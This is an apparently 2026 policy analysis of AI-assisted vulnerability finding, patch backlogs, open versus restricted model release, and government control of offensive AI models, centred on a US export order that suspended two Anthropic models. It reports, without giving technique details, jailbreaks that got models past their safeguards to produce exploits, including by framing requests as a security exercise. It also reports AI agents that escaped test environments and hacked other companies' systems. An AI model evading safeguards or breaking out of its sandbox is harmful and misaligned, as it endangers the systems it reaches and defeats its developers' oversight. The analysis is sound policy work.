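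Disclosure deadlines are supposed to make maintainers fix flaws promptly. Anthropic normally gives them 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and waits about another 45 days after a patch before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install it. Partners have also been free since May to warn others about flaws they find. For the 2,096 reports that were open in early September, the 90 days ran out in early December. If Anthropic publishes hundreds of unfixed flaws, attackers can use them. If it keeps granting extensions, maintainers have less reason to hurry, and other people may find the same flaws anyway. The ledger already lists more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that others are finding the flaws first.

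A shortage of experts limits how much money can speed up repairs. At $100 an hour, Anthropic's $35 million open-source fund would buy 350,000 hours of work. Even if each repair took 40 hours, that would be enough for 8,750 repairs, more than the number of reports Anthropic has sent. But the work has to be done by people who know the code well enough to change it without breaking something, and in many projects only one or two people do. A grant might let a volunteer give up a day job, but it can't quickly add another expert.

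Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has moved the difficulty from finding flaws to repairing them, and that defenders should judge a system by how many fixes they ship. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it. They use public counts from Firefox, surveys of how break-ins begin, and the prices brokers advertise for exploits, such as $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day. They list the costs of a repair in their equations but did not measure how those costs change as reports pile up. The Glasswing counts, most of which came out later, are better evidence for their argument.

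### When a fix helps the attacker

Until recently, few people had the skill to turn a published fix into an attack before the fix reached users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do so. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model received only information that was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

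The model produced a working attack on all six. Each took up to 48 hours (the fastest took 12) and about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on setup and testing. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, at about the same total cost. For the latest Firefox versions, the attack also depended on a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release.

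A campaign that produces thousands of fixes therefore produces as many hints. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is quick by earlier standards but slow compared with 12 hours. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is difficult for open-source projects that do all their work in public.

Installing fixes takes longer still. One November edition of *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a bulletin from the Czech academic network operator CESNET, lists 318 fixes from the software company Atlassian and 204 for Chrome, among many others. Browsers mostly update themselves, but a hospital may have to test each new version of its other software before installing it. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to findings by the credit-rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.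 A three-month delay would use up more than half of a five-month head start.

### Ten thousand flaws

The length of the gap and the repair rate together determine how many flaws defenders can fix before attackers catch up. Suppose defenders have a list of 10,000 equally dangerous flaws and repair 500 a month, counting a flaw as repaired only when users have installed the fix. If attackers take six months to get a model that can find the same flaws, defenders will have repaired 3,000 by then, and 7,000 will still be open.

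With *N* flaws and *r* repairs a month, *N* − *rg* flaws are still open at the end of a gap of *g* months. The last column below gives the exposure after the gap in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw open to attackers for one month.

| Case | Repairs a month | Gap | Open when attackers catch up | Time to repair the rest | Flaw-months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 6 months | 7,000 | 14 months | 49,000 |
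| Repair rate doubles | 1,000 | 6 months | 4,000 | 4 months | 8,000 |
| Gap halves | 500 | 3 months | 8,500 | 17 months | 72,250 |
| Both | 1,000 | 3 months | 7,000 | 7 months | 24,500 |

Wider access could change both the repair rate and the gap. It adds defenders, who may repair more, but it also adds accounts that thieves can use and answers that rivals can copy, which may let attackers catch up sooner. If it doubled the repair rate and halved the gap, the same 7,000 flaws would be open when the attackers caught up, but defenders would finish in half the time and total exposure would be half as large. Whether that is an improvement depends on how fast the attackers move. If they strike everything within a week of getting the model, as a worm like WannaCry might, the 7,000 open flaws matter most. If they work through targets slowly, total exposure matters more, and the faster repair rate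 is clearly better.

Wider access does harm when the new users find flaws but can't fix them. The repair rate then stays at 500 a month while the gap shrinks, and 8,500 flaws are open when attackers catch up. If maintainers had to spend so much time sorting reports that they repaired only 400 flaws a month, 8,800 would be open at that point, and repairing them would take another 22 months. Admitting a browser maker or a hospital's software supplier is likely to raise the repair rate because each can repair its own code, while admitting a bug hunter who sends unchecked reports to volunteers is likely to lower it.

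Glasswing's 629 open-source fixes in seven months average about 90 a month, much lower than 500. A five-month lead would therefore cover about 450 fixes. At that rate, clearing the 4,458 reports still without a fix would take more than four years.

Defenders can use the time better by repairing the worst flaws first. If 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws caused nearly all the danger, a team repairing 500 a month would finish them in two months, so even a three-month gap would be long enough. But that requires reliable severity ratings. KIberblick relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Ratings that high don't help a team decide which flaws to repair first.

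Each new model also adds to the list of flaws by finding some that the last one missed. If defenders found 1,000 new flaws a month and repaired 500, the backlog would grow by 6,000 a year, however long defenders' head start lasted.

### The case for earlier or open release

Z.ai argued for open release when it announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced tools, which it said a few companies with closed models would otherwise control. Many of these developers and teams can't get the best American models, or can get them only for limited work. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects.

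Those defenders are real, but the calculation suggests that the value of giving them access depends on what they would do with the model. A small software company that scans and repairs its own product makes everyone safer, but sending volunteers another 2,436 reports may not, at least until they have help. Z.ai also acted as though early access for defenders had some value. According to Axios, it first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments.

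A second advantage of open weights is that no gatekeeper can refuse a user, read the user's data or withdraw the model. A testing firm that has promised its clients confidentiality could keep every record on its own machines. AISI is not enthusiastic about uncontrolled release, but it lists private hosting and protection from a provider's changes among the benefits. Open models can also cost less. A long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

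Open weights also give criminals the same freedom as defenders, permanently. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for a competitor of the model's developer, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox after describing the work as a security exercise. The developer of a hosted model can admit many more defenders and still close the account of anyone who turns out to be a criminal. Most of the argument for adding defenders therefore supports earlier hosted access, and only the arguments about privacy and independence require open weights.

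Others argue that restriction is pointless because rival systems will arrive anyway. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought the agencies had concluded that nobody could keep these capabilities from malicious users any longer, and agreed with them. Events in the following months support this view, but a five-month delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it.

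Lambert goes further, and had suggested earlier in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. When Lambert suggested this, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, with little visible change. After Black October, Lambert largely stood by the view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" understated a period of expensive and difficult work for the software industry. A month or two without a disaster is weak evidence. Defenders had fixed fewer flaws by April than by August, so a Mythos leak in April would probably have done more damage than GLM-5.3 did.

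### The case for holding on longer

A longer gap can make up for slow repairs. In the example, extending it from six months to twelve would cut the number of open flaws from 7,000 to 4,000, the same improvement as doubling the repair rate. But a developer can't choose the length of the gap. If it restricts its own model for a year and an open-weight equivalent comes out after five months, the other seven months mostly keep the model from honest users.

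A developer can choose how to use the months that restricted access buys. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives large companies a useful head start, but points out that these companies depend on open-source projects without security budgets, and that the maintainers of those projects receive the vulnerability reports. A developer that restricts a model to help defenders should therefore be able to say how many repairs it is paying for and whether the number of reported flaws still unfixed is falling.

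Old devices are the hardest case for either side. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a specialist who expects cheap open-weight tools to do the most damage to devices such as security cameras, door controls and heating systems. Organisations often don't know how many of these devices they have, and rarely patch them. Some will never get a patch because the maker has stopped supporting them or gone out of business.

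For those devices, a longer restriction only delays the attacks unless the owners use the time to protect them. A hospital with 300 old cameras could use five months to find them all, move them onto a network that can't reach patient records, and replace the ones that need to stay connected. It can do all of that without an offensive model, but somebody has to tell it which cameras are affected. A maker or a national cyber agency with access to a model could do that. If nobody tells the hospital, the cameras will be just as exposed after a year's restriction as at the start.

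## What can governments require?

Developers usually decide who may use their offensive models, but in June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic with a letter sent under export law. Within hours, nobody could use the company's two newest models. Governments had been applying export law to hacking tools since 2013, and early versions of those rules nearly covered people who report security flaws.

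### Export rules and criminal law

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including the United States and most of Europe but not China, to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The members agree on a list of items to control, and each puts it into its own law. In December 2013, after researchers traced European spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, the members added controls on *intrusion software*.

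The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. A working exploit for the clinic's booking program could fit this definition. The members listed products that create, deliver or control intrusion software, such as Hacking Team's spying system, and the technology for developing it, including know-how, but they didn't list exploits themselves.

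The rule's coverage of know-how caused much of the trouble, because a researcher who explains to a foreign software maker how to exploit its product is sending know-how abroad. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a version of the rule that would have required a licence for every country except Canada, and would normally have refused one for products with zero-day capabilities. Google replied that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders. Later that year HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it found Japan's version of the rule too hard to comply with.

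The department shelved its draft, and American negotiators went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how that people share to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack. The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original text. Its licence exception lets companies export most of these tools to most countries without applying. They still need licences for many sales to the governments of countries such as China and Russia, and they can't use the exception if they have reason to know that the buyer will attack systems without permission.

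Export controls on intrusion tools are poorly suited to offensive models. They cover a product only if it is specially designed for intrusion software. GPT-6 Cyber might qualify, but Astra, a general model with much of the same skill, probably wouldn't. American export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can download, so they don't cover Metasploit and probably wouldn't cover open weights. If the rules did cover hosted models, a company that checks every customer could need a licence, while one that gives its weights away would not.

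Criminal law separates testers from criminals by intent. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, requires members to ban making or supplying a tool designed mainly for computer crime if the maker or supplier intends someone to use it that way. It expressly exempts authorised testing. British law also covers suppliers who believe someone is likely to use the tool for an offence. That could worry any developer with millions of users, but under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the tool is sold through legitimate channels and has many honest users.

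Intent is a good test in court, after investigators have seen what somebody did with a tool, but it is much less useful to a developer deciding how to respond to a request for an exploit. The United States emphasizes enforcing existing laws. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the President directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

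### The June order, step by step

The same executive order set up a voluntary process for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency would run classified tests of the models' hacking skill, and that developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models early. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the President expressly disclaimed any authority to create licences or permits for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence.

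Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited two legal powers, one over emerging technology essential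 to national security and the other over items that a foreign military intelligence service might use.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

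The two sides gave different accounts of what led to this. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, contrasts this with Anthropic's position that the technique had found only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

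Anthropic later published its evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not stop anyone from obtaining that demonstration. The government has not published anything to the contrary, although it may have evidence it can't share.

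The government has a better case on Anthropic's response. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If Sacks's account is accurate, the administration had asked for something Anthropic could do fairly quickly.

Congress had trouble finding out how the department reached its decision. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick who had done the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them by the same standard, and what would get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He admitted that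 no other agencies had reviewed the order, but said the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

The government backed down in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, stayed offline longer than Mythos 5, which did not, because the government could list Mythos's users but not Fable's.

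On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about any malicious use it saw, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

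- *Early access.* Government testers get the most capable models, and the safeguards around them, before a broad release.
- *Warnings.* Anthropic tells the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- *Research.* It provides staff and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- *Standards.* It works with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

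The settlement also inconvenienced users, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

OpenAI got similar treatment without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed but described the arrangement as a short-term step.

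### Controlling a hosted model by nationality

The order showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in one evening. That speed would be valuable if a model really were about to cause a disaster. By comparison, Fortra and its partners took two years to cut the number of cracked copies of Cobalt Strike by 80%.

Nationality is a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. Amazon's technique would have worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and a spy could steal or borrow an American's account. A German volunteer who used Fable to review her own code would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written. Rozenshtein adds that shutting out foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

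Checking nationality is also difficult because many people use a model through another company's software and never sign up with the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to identify every internal tool, automated agent and sales platform that might pass a foreign employee's request to either model.

Anthropic would cope somewhat better with a second order on Mythos, because individuals who apply for access now show a government photo ID. But a driving licence doesn't usually prove citizenship, and an organisation with Red Team Access may have 75 users. A similar second order on Fable would probably lead Anthropic to shut it down again.

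It isn't clear that the law allowed the order. The weights never left Anthropic's servers. The export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and companies have relied on that advice ever since. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

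The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's skill through distillation, so giving access is much like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with the existing rule for ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but giving them the compiled program doesn't, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct some of the source from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a model's answers an export.

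Rozenshtein considers a more promising argument, that some of the answers might be controlled technology. An exploit that Mythos writes for a user in another country is a plausible example. The argument would support a ban on sending exploits abroad without a licence, but it is a weak basis for stopping a Canadian from asking Fable to edit a letter, unless the department could show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

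Export lawyers don't all agree. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sides with the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they are meant to control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the order a week later, before the question was settled.

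The threat remains even though the order has ended. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order. Developers will probably treat that voluntary process as compulsory if the bureau can restrict their models for skipping it. Publishing the rule would be fairer. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that concern it and list them in a control that applies to every developer, so that companies would at least know in advance which models need a licence.

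### Promises and laws now in place

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

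On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it must set standards for its internal controls and create an independent committee to review whether it is keeping to the Accord. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force.

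Nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor, as IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) notes. For offensive models, this matters more than the dates. An auditor who examined only how Fable responds to the public would miss the contractors' accounts, the test environments and the protection of the weights. Most of the year's worst failures involved contractors' accounts or test environments. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Publishing a summary of each audit, including what the auditor wasn't allowed to see, would help outsiders judge how thorough it was.

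The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the Act, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, makes offensive hacking one of four risks signatories must always assess. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

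The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The Act exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model goes on the market, which is a difficulty for the Commission. Its preamble suggests that a model used only for a company's internal work often won't count as on the market. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers most of the Hugging Face break-in, which it attributes mainly to a research model it never meant to release. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could reply that an agent attacking another company's live systems was operating in those conditions.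 The Commission's reading seems better, though a court might disagree.

California's law, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days.

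But the definitions leave gaps for offensive models. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy agency could copy Mythos without creating a duty to report the theft as such an incident. A cyberattack counts towards the law's definition of catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. That condition fits an escaped agent better than a criminal who directs a model step by step, although the criminal may do just as much harm.

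New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Pillsbury mentions a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, so these laws may not all last.

The main rules differ most in what they cover inside a company:

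| Rule | Can the government enforce it? | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | No | No | Early government testing, up to 30 days before |
| June export order (lifted) | Yes, if the courts accept it | Foreign employees | All foreign users |
| White House Accord | No | Safety teams and auditors, in areas still undefined | The same |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines and sales bans | Only partly, because of the exemption for research | Yes |
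| California's law | Yes, with fines | Summaries of internal risk; security of unreleased weights | Published reports on new models |

Rules on release alone would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in. Developers run the strongest versions of these models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than any customer's version has, so a rule that starts at release misses some of the riskiest months. Every rule in the table also depends, at least at first, on the developer to report what happens during internal use. Auditors and protected whistleblowers are among the few ways a government can learn about an incident that the developer hasn't noticed or doesn't want to disclose.

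### Governments as customers

Governments also want to use these models. Some US agencies were on the June list for Mythos 5. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI gave NATO this access in November, and that NATO operators built and ran agents in an exercise with the company's help.

This gives a government several kinds of influence over the same company. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, and Anthropic was still fighting this in court when the export letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right. No public proof exists that the earlier dispute influenced the Commerce Department. But a developer that has just refused a contract or declined to loosen its safeguards for an agency could reasonably fear that its next model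 will have trouble getting clearance. The officials who buy these models should therefore have no part in deciding whether other people may use them.

An agency's own use also needs limits. Suppose a defence ministry buys a model to protect its networks and then wants to break into another country's. Authorised scope doesn't help here, because the target's owner will never give permission. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A contract could at least state whether the agency may use the model for attacks, who keeps the logs, and whether any flaws it finds must go through the government's process for deciding which ones to disclose.

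Allied governments can lose access because of a dispute they are not part of. Axios reported that the June order stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still asking the US government to let it restore access for its foreign partners. Britain's AI Security Institute then lost its early access to new models for part of the autumn.

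The United States has reasons to be careful about giving allies access. Each foreign agency is another place where an account could be stolen, and American hospitals and power companies want help too. But an ally that builds a model into its defences needs it most in a crisis, which is also when Washington is most likely to impose restrictions. If the ally can't count on keeping the model, it may choose a Chinese open-weight one that it can run on its own machines, which Washington would presumably consider a worse outcome.

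A standing agreement could name the allied agencies that would keep access under any future order. Lutnick's list of approved organisations shows that this works, and it would work better if officials drew up the list before an emergency. OpenAI's arrangement with NATO is a useful start, but OpenAI can't guarantee that the US government will never interrupt it.

### Who should hold the decision

Developers have the strongest claim to make everyday decisions about access, because they know the most about their models and can act quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any law required it. During the June dispute, it could compare Fable 5 with its other models and tell within days whether the reported jailbreak was unusual. A developer can also adjust an approved user's access the same day something looks wrong.

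A developer profits from wide access and may lose customers if it waits while a rival doesn't. Voluntary restraint is least effective at the companies that care least about the risks. OpenAI's leadership may have been right to release Astra despite its Critical rating, but no outsider could have stopped the release if that decision had been wrong.

Licensing would bind every developer in the country equally, so careful companies wouldn't lose business to careless ones. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, and that there should be protection against favouritism. A law could also give developers a published standard and a right of appeal, neither of which Anthropic had in June.

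A government could require a licence for each user or for the model itself. The export bureau handles roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, for everything from computer chips to aircraft parts. If 200,000 of the defenders who Anthropic expects will need advanced tools each had to apply, their applications would equal five years of the bureau's current workload. Google's objection from 2015 would apply again, on a larger scale. A government could more sensibly license the model once and set conditions for how the developer checks its users. Even then, an American licence wouldn't bind Z.ai or Moonshot, and officials under political pressure might grant or refuse it for bad reasons.

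A joint review board would bring together developers, defenders and government agencies, somewhat as the American board for undisclosed flaws does for agencies with different interests. It could catch mistakes that each group would make alone. In June, for example, a few engineers on such a board could have tried Amazon's prompts on several other models and learned within a day or two whether Fable 5 differed from them. A hospital group on the board could have explained what a shutdown would interrupt.

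But rivals on such a board might gain from delaying a competitor's model, and intelligence agencies might not want defenders to fix certain flaws. Some evidence would be classified, so not every member could see it. If the board could only advise, a company or a president could ignore it. If its approval were required, every disagreement would delay defenders.

Dividing the work among the developer, the board and the government seems better than giving all of it to any one of them. The developer would admit and remove users. The board would review the conditions for each model and publish its reasons. The government would keep a legal power to suspend access in an emergency, since a company may refuse to stop and a board may take too long.

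That power should have limits that the June order lacked. The government would have to give the developer its evidence, test comparable models by the same standard, and go to a judge if it wanted the suspension to last longer than, say, 14 days. Those 14 days would have ended on 26 June, four days before Lutnick lifted the order.

An emergency order should also restrict the dangerous function instead of a group of people. While the government investigated, it could have required Anthropic to block more of Fable's cybersecurity answers for everyone. Programmers would have had more refusals for a few weeks, but everybody else could have kept using the model. Anthropic tightened those safeguards anyway, after the shutdown.
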